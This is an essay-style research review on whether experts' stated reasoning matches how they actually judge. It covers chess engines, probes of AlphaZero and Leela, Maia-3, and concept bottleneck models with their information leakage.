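In another of Harries's experiments, 30 doctors chose which facts about a patient to see before making a judgment. The weights they had stated resembled how often they looked at each fact more than how much it affected their decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* also describes this experiment. A chess master may similarly say "outpost" because they always check for outposts, even if king safety usually decides the move. The word would then be a poor guide to the master's preferences, though it would fairly describe what they pay attention to.

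### Recognizing one's own weights

Judges might know their weights without being able to put numbers on them. Reilly and Doherty tested this by asking students to pick their own estimated weights out of a collection that included other people's. The students had judged jobs in a 1989 study and possible roommates in a 1992 study, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. Harries reports that in both studies the students recognized their own weights much more often than they would have by chance.

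Harries repeated the test with 30 doctors, an average of ten months after they had made their judgments. Each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of estimated weights and had three guesses at which chart was their own, so the probability of guessing correctly by luck was 25%. Seventeen doctors identified their weights for prescribing cholesterol drugs, and 12 identified their weights for migraine drugs.

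This suggests that the doctors knew something about their own habits, but not necessarily through introspection. Those who recognized their estimated weights had not stated their weights significantly more accurately than the others. Doctors were also no better at recognizing the weights they had stated, with 18 and 12 successes. Harries suggests that they may have picked whichever chart looked most like accepted good practice, which would often be the right one for a doctor with conventional habits. Asking a colleague to pick out the doctor's chart would help test this explanation.

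Another way to test an account is to see what someone else can do with it. Harries mentions a 1983 study by Ekegren in which people described their way of judging well enough for others to reproduce their judgments. In a 1989 experiment by Mathews and colleagues, people learned a task by practice and described what they had learned. Others who followed the descriptions did better than chance, but always worse than those who wrote them. Human readers can fill some gaps in an account from their own knowledge, so a traditional computer program, which cannot, is a stricter test of what the account contains.

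### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying a large set of "if … then" rules from a field such as medicine. To build one, a programmer called a knowledge engineer traditionally interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules, tested them and asked more questions. In the review *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the machine learning pioneer Michie (1985) recalls that experts were surprisingly confident they could supply the rules. But after nearly ten years of work, no more than ten systems earned money, by Michie's count. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts the "bottleneck problem" of applied AI.

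Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh concluded from its tests that the more complex a skill was, the larger the share of it that experts could not put into words, and that they reached this limit "surprisingly soon". Michie called what experts can do "know-how" and what they can explain "say-how". The review gives no figures from these tests, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence was.

Michie also observed that experts usually train apprentices by showing them a carefully chosen series of examples, rather than by reciting rules. Michie therefore proposed letting computers learn from examples too, through induction, in which a program looks for rules that fit cases with known answers.

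Experts would still be needed to tell the program what to measure. Michie thought they did this well even when they could not state whole rules, although they often included unnecessary measurements. The results on cue weights were similar. Judges mostly named cues that mattered but overstated how many they used. Michie suspected that measurements the program didn't need might still serve some purpose for the expert.

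Michie's best example is a 1970s project on diagnosing soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a specialist, worked with programmers to write rules for telling 19 of the diseases apart. The rules correctly diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases. A program that learned its own rules from 307 diagnosed plants got all but one of the 376 right. Jacobsen then worked hard to improve his rules and reached 93%, but eventually gave up and adopted the program's rules for his own reference.

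This is good evidence that Jacobsen's rules were an incomplete guide to soybean diseases, but weaker evidence that they were an incomplete account of his own skill, because Michie doesn't report how well Jacobsen would have diagnosed the same plants. If he would also have been wrong about one plant in six, his first rules might have described his thinking perfectly. The rules may have improved later because Jacobsen remembered things he had left out, or because he learned something new from the errors.

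Testing an account of how an expert decides requires comparing it with the expert's own decisions. Michie describes such a test of EARL, a system that diagnoses faults in large electrical transformers from the gases dissolved in their cooling fluid. EARL's diagnoses matched the expert's in all 30 test cases, though the system and the expert may have reached them by different steps.

### Chess rules that a master could not read

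The computer scientist Ross Quinlan applied induction to a chess ending in which one side has a king and rook and the other has a king and knight. The task was to recognize positions where the side with the rook has a move after which it can capture the knight or give checkmate, whatever the opponent replies. Chess masters take up to half a minute to do this and occasionally get it wrong.

Quinlan's program, ID3, produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. It first builds a tree that correctly classifies a small set of example positions, then tests the tree on other positions. It adds the positions that the tree gets wrong to the set and builds a new tree from the larger set. The program repeats this until it has tested enough new positions without finding an error.

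For the chess ending, Quinlan worked out 49 attributes of a position for the program to use. The program then produced a tree with 84 tests from 715 examples in 34 seconds. Quinlan had also spent months writing a program for the same task by hand, acting as both expert and knowledge engineer. The handwritten program was as accurate as the tree but ran five times slower.

Michie's group showed the tree to a chess master, who could make no sense of it. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett had the same experience with rules for another ending. Michie worried about what this would mean for programs that control nuclear power stations, and recommended dividing a problem into parts small enough for people to understand the rules for each. WILLARD, a system for forecasting thunderstorms, had 30 such parts and learned its rules from about 140 examples.

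Induction can learn from answers that a computer has worked out by exhaustive calculation, so the tree's rules need not contain the know-how that masters cannot express, or anything else about how people play. The tree described which positions were won, and the master's failure to understand it suggests that masters recognize those positions in some other way. Quinlan's handwritten program also shows that someone could state a correct method in full, given several months. These results show that induction produces working rules faster, but not that masters describe their own thinking inaccurately.

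### The end of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation

Chess engines look several moves ahead and then evaluate the resulting positions. For years, the leading engine Stockfish did this with a handwritten formula. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the formula as a function of "various chess concepts, handcrafted by experts". It included the engine's outpost rule, and researchers have since used parts of the formula to label positions for probes. The developers adjusted the formula by having versions of the engine play each other, so its numbers were never meant to be the weights that masters use.

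In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that had learned from millions of examples to evaluate positions. In 60,000 fast test games against the version with the handwritten evaluation, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63%, or an advantage of about 93 Elo points. The next release used the network by default. The developers reported that, against the previous release, it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost.

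The developers kept the old formula for another three years, partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. It didn't, and they deleted the formula in 2023. In a note reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the engine's strength, although it made up about a quarter of the code. The formula was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*. A player with that disadvantage would expect to score about 19%.

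This history is strong evidence that the formula did not fully capture what makes a position good. Programmers had years to refine it and could test every change in thousands of games, but a network still evaluated positions much better. The formula may have lacked important features or combined the right ones too simply.

However, nobody designed the formula to reproduce masters' judgments, so replacing it is weak evidence about whether masters accurately describe how they think. A stronger evaluation may even be less like a master's. The formula's earlier success does not support the accuracy of stated concepts either. Stockfish could already beat any human with it, but much of the engine's strength came from examining millions of positions, which no master can do. The network also learned from evaluations that an engine had produced by looking several moves ahead. For the first networks,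 those evaluations probably relied on the handwritten formula, so some of what people had said about chess may have reached the network indirectly.

Features that people can name have since returned as inputs to the network. In 2026, the developers of Stockfish 18 added inputs describing threats, and Stockfish 19 added "pawn-pair features" (NextChessMove, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). People choose which features the network receives directly, and training determines how much each one counts and how it combines with the rest. Michie recommended a similar division of labor in 1985, but the Stockfish developers keep an input because it helps the engine win games, whether or not a master would mention it.

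## Looking for experts' chess concepts inside neural networks

Before Stockfish's developers deleted their handwritten evaluation formula, researchers had used it to look for chess concepts inside neural networks. The formula gave a number for king safety, threats and other concepts in any position, so researchers used probes to check whether a network's activations contained the same information.

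### How a probe works

Suppose a layer of a network has n activations, z₁ to zₙ. To estimate a concept with a numerical value, such as king safety, a linear probe uses a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

This is the weighted sum from judgment analysis, with activations in place of cues and the concept in place of the expert's judgment. A computer again finds the weights, along with a constant b, by regression, without changing the network.

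For a yes-or-no concept such as "outpost", the probe puts the sum s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into a probability. If the sum for a position is 1.5, the estimated probability of an outpost is 82%.

With thousands of weights, a probe can fit accidental features of its training positions. Researchers therefore score it on new positions and usually add a penalty to the error that the computer minimizes:

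average error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A larger λ pushes more of the weights to zero, producing a sparse probe that uses only a small share of the activations.

For numerical concepts, the score is usually r², which is 1 if every estimate is correct and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is usually accuracy, and guessing gives 50% if half of the positions contain the concept.

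### What a score needs to be compared with

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The score alone isn't enough to tell, because a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The concept may be easy to compute from the input, as the number of pawns is. Even a network with random weights transforms its input in ways that can help a probe. A flexible probe may also memorize its training examples. Researchers can check for these problems by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels.

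In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) devised a control for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference measures how much the network's handling of real Hex patterns helps the probe.

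A probe's score can hold up in these comparisons even if the network does not use the concept. The probe may be detecting something else that tends to occur with the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that mainly detects which word is present. A probe for king safety might detect whether the queens are still on the board. The network may also contain information that its later layers do not use.

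Testing for use requires changing the activations. One method removes whatever the probe was reading. If h is the list of activations and w the list of the probe's weights, the altered activations are

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

where h·w means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe's weighted sum is now the same for every position. If the network stops choosing knight moves to outposts, it was probably using the information. If nothing changes, it may have stored the same information elsewhere. Another method copies the relevant part of the activations from a position with an outpost into one without, to see whether the network starts to behave as if the outpost were there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, recommends such tests. It advises against using probe scores alone to conclude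 that a model uses a concept, or using a low score to conclude that the concept is absent.

Experiments outside chess support both warnings. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that when a language model judged whether statements were true, the features that mattered most to a probe overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features that mattered to both changed the answers much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read the count from last-layer activations that no longer affected the answer. Some middle-layer activations did affect the answer, but probes could recover little about the count from them.

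### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study of chess concepts in neural networks. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. AlphaZero was a demanding test because it had learned chess only from self-play.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 games in a database of human play. For each position, they computed concept values using parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation formula and 116 functions they wrote themselves. Some of these functions checked simple things, such as whether a player has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained a separate sparse probe on every layer of the network at many points during its million training steps. They trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. For comparison,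 they also trained probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and with random labels.

For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first few layers and leveled off, typically after the tenth of the network's 20 layers. In an earlier, longer version of the article, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation reached an r² above 0.75. These results are good evidence that a network can develop information matching human chess concepts without learning them from people.

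Other concepts followed different patterns. Information about whether the opponent threatened checkmate became easier to read all the way through the network. Scores for threats in general and for the difference in material (the pieces each side has left) peaked in early layers and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never scored well. They note that this could be a side effect of sparse probes, because a position usually contains more pawns than any other kind of piece.

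They also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from human concepts. They recovered roughly the piece values that beginners learn, such as how many pawns a rook is worth, using only the number of pieces of each type. Material became important first, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight after about 32,000 training steps. This comes closer to showing what the network uses, but it is still a correlation.

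Kramnik's comments are consistent with the other results, which he hadn't seen when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He judged that the version trained for 16,000 steps had only a crude sense of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety. An expert's vocabulary can therefore describe a player's strengths and weaknesses fairly well from its games, but this doesn't show that the same words describe how Kramnik finds his own moves.

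### Whose concepts these are

The article refers to human concepts but defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The probes tested whether AlphaZero's activations matched programmers' formulas, since the researchers did not ask players which concepts they used. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's and that different engines would give different numbers.

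In the 12 positions where the probe's estimate erred most in White's favor, Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because the engine looks further ahead during exchanges, but AlphaZero's network apparently has to account for it. A disagreement between the probe and the formula may therefore reflect how the two programs divide work between evaluation and search rather than how human-like either one is.

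Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, came closer to testing experts' own words. They collected about 10,000 Go games that volunteer reviewers had annotated for weaker players, with more than 450,000 comments. They trained probes on the activations of two Go networks to predict whether the comment on a position would contain terms such as "ko" (a repeating capture) or "wall". They compared these terms with ordinary words and wrote rules for detecting four patterns on the board.

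They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random position with the word or pattern above a random position without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Probes for the four patterns averaged 0.96 in one network and 0.98 in the other, while probes for the reviewers' terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70. Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise in the comments. Reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and often leave out obvious features. The reviewers' terms were still easier to predict than ordinary words. Probes for the patterns were most accurate on early layers, and probes for the reviewers' terms on later ones.

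These comments are stated concepts, but the reviewers are not describing how they choose moves. A reviewer who writes "bad shape" is teaching someone else about a move the reviewer did not play.

### The claim that deep layers become alien

Lomasov and colleagues reached a more dramatic conclusion using a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They took positions with six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 standard chess positions that experts had selected and labeled. They also created 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorized openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labeled these new positions.

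The researchers used three probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer network. The first, a "concept vector", learns a weighted sum of activations that is higher for positions with the concept than for positions without it. The second is an ordinary logistic probe. Both read activations only from the symbol for the network's chosen move, which comes at the end of the input. The third is a small neural network that reads the activations for all 79 symbols.

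The table gives the accuracy of the first two probes after training on standard positions.

| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic probe, standard chess | Logistic probe, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
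| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues summarize this as "early layers think like humans, late layers think like aliens." They argue that the network becomes less human as it gets better at choosing moves, and they take the lower scores on Chess960 as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than abstract understanding.

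### Whether the network relies on memory

The paper puts the drop in accuracy on Chess960 at 10–20%, but the drops across all three probes range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average less than 8. Even as a share of the original accuracy, none is more than about 15%.

The samples are also small. If a test used 40 positions with a concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The general decline is probably real, since it appears for all six concepts and all three probes, but the figures for individual concepts are imprecise. When the researchers trained and tested the logistic probe only on Chess960, its accuracy for knight outposts was 58.9%, lower than after training on standard chess. They suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that the probe was trained on only about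 32 examples of outposts in each round of testing.

A real drop could also have several causes. Different experts labeled the two sets and may have applied the concepts differently. The probe, rather than the network, may have learned features specific to standard chess. The network itself plausibly relies to some extent on familiar positions, since it plays much worse at Chess960.

But relying on familiar patterns would not make the network unlike people, since masters' intuition seems to depend on them too. To show that the network is less human in this respect, the researchers would have needed to test players on the same positions, perhaps by asking them to spot outposts in a few seconds. Experts supplied only the labels, and the researchers collected no data on people's thinking.

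### Whether concepts disappear in deep layers

Early layers are close to the input, which is a more basic problem for the evidence that deep layers represent chess in ways alien to humans. Whether a knight stands on an outpost depends on a few pieces on nearby squares. If a probe could find outposts almost as well from the raw board, its success at layer 2 would be weak evidence of how the network processes a position. Tomlin and colleagues found this pattern in Go, where simple arrangements of stones were easiest to detect near the input.

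Lomasov and colleagues report no probe trained on the raw board, on an untrained network or on random labels, in either their paper or its appendix. They did use cross-validation, testing each probe on positions left out of its training. This prevents memorized positions from inflating the scores but can't show how much of the score comes from the input.

The chosen move may give the first two probes another shortcut. In positions labeled "advancing the f, g or h pawns", the network may often choose to advance one of those pawns. These probes read the activations for that move, so they might recognize the label from the move alone. Early layers probably preserve which move it is, while later layers mainly evaluate how good it is. Scores could therefore start high and decline with depth, even if the network had no concept of a pawn advance as a strategy. Training a probe on the move alone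 would be an easy way to check.

The highest figures may also make the early layers look better than they are. The concept vector seems to be scored on how often it ranks pairs of positions correctly, which is easier than labeling single positions. If the probe's sums for positions with and without a concept follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that labels 76% of single positions correctly will rank about 84% of pairs correctly. These figures are close to the average accuracies of the logistic probe and the concept vector on standard chess, so the two may have found about the same amount of information.

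The third probe's results show that a low score doesn't mean the information is missing. This probe receives everything the logistic probe receives, plus the activations for the other 78 symbols, and its formula allows it to copy the logistic probe's solution exactly. Yet on standard chess it averaged 62.5%, compared with 76.5% for the logistic probe, because it did not learn to extract the information from so few examples. The low scores at layer 15 could have a similar cause if deeper layers encode the concepts in a more complicated way.

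Even if the information really is gone by layer 15, the network may already have used it. The network might use an outpost to evaluate a move and then pass on only the evaluation. Similarly, when a master decides to put a knight on d5, the nerve signals that control the master's hand presumably carry little information about outposts, but we wouldn't conclude that the master had stopped thinking like a human.

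Other networks do not show a general loss of human concepts with depth. In AlphaZero, most of the scores leveled off instead of collapsing, and the reviewers' terms in Go were easiest to predict from later layers. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that the best layer for probing a pattern depended on how soon the pattern mattered. Probes detected it best in the final layers when it was enough to win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful only in the long run. These networks differ in design and training, so the results don't prove that Lomasov and colleagues are wrong about theirs. But they make it unlikely that a network has to lose human concepts to play well.

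### What deep layers do in other chess networks

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. They took the part of the network that chooses a move from the final layer's output and applied it to the output of each earlier layer. Using the first six of its 15 layers in this way, the network played at an Elo rating of about 600 to 1,000, compared with about 2,270 for the full network. That is beginner level, so any human-like thinking in these layers would resemble a beginner's. This method may underestimate early layers, though, because the move-choosing part was trained to work with the final one.

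They also used Stockfish's formula to measure which concepts each layer's preferred moves would promote. Early and middle layers favored attacking the opponent's king and creating threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and limiting the opponent's threats. As a result, the network sometimes rejected a winning sacrifice that an earlier layer had found. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which this happened.

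They tested whether caution was the cause by changing the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of those puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the share it solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger improvement than random changes produced. A concept with an ordinary chess name therefore helps explain what the deepest layers do. Sandmann and colleagues warn that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network encodes, and that many of the network's features probably don't match them neatly.

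A network that imitates people gives a more direct reason not to assume that deeper layers are less human. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined Maia-3, which learned to predict human players' moves. Its input includes an Elo rating, so a researcher can have it predict a weak or a strong player's move without changing its weights.

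Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman switched off one head at a time and recorded how much the network's score for a particular move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by its effect. For example, if heads in layer 2 had a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 6 had a total effect of 1, the average would be (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3.

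Litman applied this to forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the Elo setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 steps. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount throughout, while some heads in deeper layers contributed several times more at high settings.

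Blunders became less likely at higher settings, but the calculations behind them also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, so the shift was not just the network becoming more confident in good moves. A different way of measuring depth gave similar results.

Maia-3 relied more on deeper processing when imitating the best human players. We might expect the opposite if deeper processing were less human. Litman compares this with evidence that people plan further ahead as they become more skilled, but the comparison is loose because a network layer isn't equivalent to a move planned ahead. The shift is also less than one layer out of eight, and the main results come from a single model. Litman did not test whether concepts such as "outpost" become harder to read in deeper layers, and a network can predict people's moves without thinking as they do. The result therefore shows only that a layer's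 depth is no evidence against its being human-like.

### What probe scores can tell us about human thought

A high score with good controls shows that a network has information matching the labels. AlphaZero has some information that people have words for, which was not guaranteed. If changing the activations also changes the network's moves in the expected way, the concept helps explain how the network plays.

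Neither result shows whether masters use the concept when they choose a move. Suppose masters choose a knight move because they recognize a familiar position, and only afterwards explain it by saying "outpost". They would label positions the same way as masters who do look for outposts, so the probe would get the same score.

A low score is even harder to interpret. It could reflect a weak probe, too few examples, a disagreement over definitions or information that the network has already used. Even a network that closely resembles human masters could score low. Masters may store many separate patterns with no general idea of an outpost connecting them, as in Gobet and Chassy's program. If so, a probe trained to detect outposts on some squares of the board might do badly on other squares when applied to a network that copied the masters.

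Researchers could test this by training the same probes on a program designed to model human chess perception. If the probes scored poorly there too, a low score would not be a sign that a network thinks differently from people. Researchers could also show masters and a network pairs of positions that differ mainly in whether a knight has an outpost, and compare how much the difference changes each one's choice of move. That would measure the concept's effect on both people and the network without relying on anyone's explanation.

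Dropping the list of concepts only partly removes the problem. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in AlphaZero's later layers, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero that people do not already have. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) used a program to find recurring features in Leela's activations, then looked at the positions where each feature was most active. He linked one feature to the protection of pieces and another to threats by rooks. A person still had to name the features by looking at chess positions and deciding what they seemed to have in common.

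## Training models to use concepts that experts have named

A probe can show that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. Developers have tried to guarantee that it does by building the concept into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, and another part computes the answer from those predictions alone. Anyone who reads the predicted concepts should therefore be able to see everything the answer depends on, but often they can't.

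### How a concept bottleneck model works

Suppose a developer wants a network to evaluate chess positions by king safety, knight outposts and pawn structure. The first part of the network reads the position and outputs a number for each concept, such as a 0.9 probability that White has an outpost. The second part computes the evaluation from these three numbers alone. To train the network, the developer needs positions that have a correct evaluation and that somebody has labeled for all three concepts.

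Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks and compared three ways of training them. In independent training, the second part learns from people's concept labels. In sequential training, the first part learns the concepts, and the second part then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the computer minimizes

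error in the answer + λ × (error in concept 1 + … + error in concept k)

The developer chooses λ. If it is close to zero, the labels have little effect and the model is almost an ordinary network. A large λ makes the model match the labels closely, even if its answers become somewhat less accurate.

This design also lets a person correct a concept while using the model. If the chess model gives 0.9 for an outpost but a master sees that a black pawn can chase the knight away, the master can change the number to 0. If the model's second part counts an outpost as worth 0.6 pawns, the evaluation then drops by 0.54 pawns. An ordinary network has no single number for "outpost" that the master could change.

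### Results with knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the other, it identified 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The table shows the errors on new images. The knee errors are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large mistakes more weight.

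| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no named concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using named concepts didn't hurt performance on the knee X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The knee task favors stated concepts, though, because radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the grade. The concepts therefore partly define the right answer, whereas no rule in chess defines a good move by whether it creates an outpost. For this reason, the model's success on the X-rays doesn't show how a radiologist recognizes arthritis.

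The researchers simulated corrections by radiologists and birders by replacing the models' predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, inserting the correct concepts slightly increased the error. The second part of that model had apparently learned to use the concept scores for something other than what their names described.

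### How a score can carry unnamed information

Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the concept scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. It can happen because a label is usually yes or no, while a score can be any number in between. The chess model might output 0.97 for an outpost when Black's king is exposed and 0.91 when it is safe. Both numbers count as a correct "yes", but the second part of the model can learn to use the difference, and it would then be responding to king safety through a score labeled "outpost".

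Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with a task in which the concepts were useless. A model had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers had removed every four and five, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The model should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which here is 19 percentage points.

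The first part of the model learned the two concepts before the second part learned about odd and even numbers, so training never rewarded the first part for storing whether a digit was odd or even. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the score for "is a four" reflects how much a digit resembles a four, and the other digits resemble it to different degrees depending on their shapes.

They also tested what happens when an important concept is missing. In artificial data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, the answer was "yes" if at least two were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. They measured how often each model ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of the two labeled concepts scored 0.875. That is the best possible score from those values, because in a quarter of such pairs both cases have exactly one of the two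 concepts, which doesn't indicate which case is the "yes". The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third concept.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem with the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 for jointly trained models with all ten. A radiologist who read the one named score would have learned little about why such a model gave its grade.

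Independent training largely avoided this. Models trained sequentially did slightly better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the tenth. The differences are small, but they fit Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that leakage can occur without joint training.

### Predicting the concept from the answer

The bird photographs allow a simpler shortcut. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, because the original labels contained many errors. A model that recognizes the species can therefore predict every concept label correctly without detecting any of the concepts, even when the bird's legs or tail are out of view.

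Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated how much models rely on this. They trained classifiers on CUB's original labels, which describe what one crowd worker saw in each bird photograph. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds, while common bottleneck models reach over 70%. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because the workers made mistakes and a model may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels miss.

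They then changed which parts of a photograph the model could use for each concept score. With the whole image available, the scores were enough to identify 72% of the birds. When each score had to come from a patch 33 pixels square, this fell to 43%. With these patches, the scores for head concepts came from near the correct part of the bird 80% of the time, but those for body concepts did so only 18% of the time, because the model often used the head instead. After training on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, so the model's reliance on the wrong part of the bird depends partly on how people label the data.

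Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't solve the problem. In a jointly trained model, the share of birds whose species could be identified from the scores fell only slightly, from 69.0% to 68.5%, because 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to distinguish 200 species.

### How leakage differs from a made-up reason

An experienced birder might recognize a species at a glance and then mention its striped wings without having looked at them, knowing that the species has them. A model that computes its "striped wings" score from the bird's head does something similar. Both descriptions fit the bird, but they don't explain how the birder or the model recognized it.

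The comparison has an important limit, because a post hoc explanation comes after a judgment and plays no part in it, while a strict bottleneck computes the scores first and bases its answer only on them. The score for "striped wings" does help produce the answer, but it represents something other than striped wings, so the mismatch is more like using a word in a private sense than making up a reason.

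Some related models resemble the made-up reason more closely. A concept embedding model represents each concept as a list of numbers. It shows the user a single score for each concept but computes its answer from the full lists. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the birds, but a classifier that used only the displayed scores identified 52.2%. In another test, they blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to. The concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

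Standard measures of leakage can miss this kind of failure. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of model and found almost no leakage in one called ECBM. Its leakage was low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't need to carry extra information.

Models are also much easier to check than people. A researcher can change one of a model's scores, blur one wing in an image or run the same image again, but cannot do anything comparable to a chess master's thoughts. Leakage, the extra information that a model's scores carry beyond the named concepts, may sometimes be less misleading than it sounds. A master who calls an outpost "strong" conveys more than a yes-or-no label does, and some of the extra information in the scores may be of this kind.

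Removing all leakage would still not show how experts think, because the developer chose the concepts and forced the model to use them. If the model performs well, the concepts are sufficient for the task, but experts may do the task in some other way.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Experts often leave things out, as surgeons did when teaching an operation. If a missing concept matters to the answer, a strict bottleneck model will be less accurate. A developer can avoid this loss of accuracy by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed activations that can carry other information to the answer.

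*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) measured the difference using only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained model without a side channel identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3%. Because Espinosa Zarlenga shortened the list deliberately, we can't tell from this difference how much experts' own lists usually leave out.

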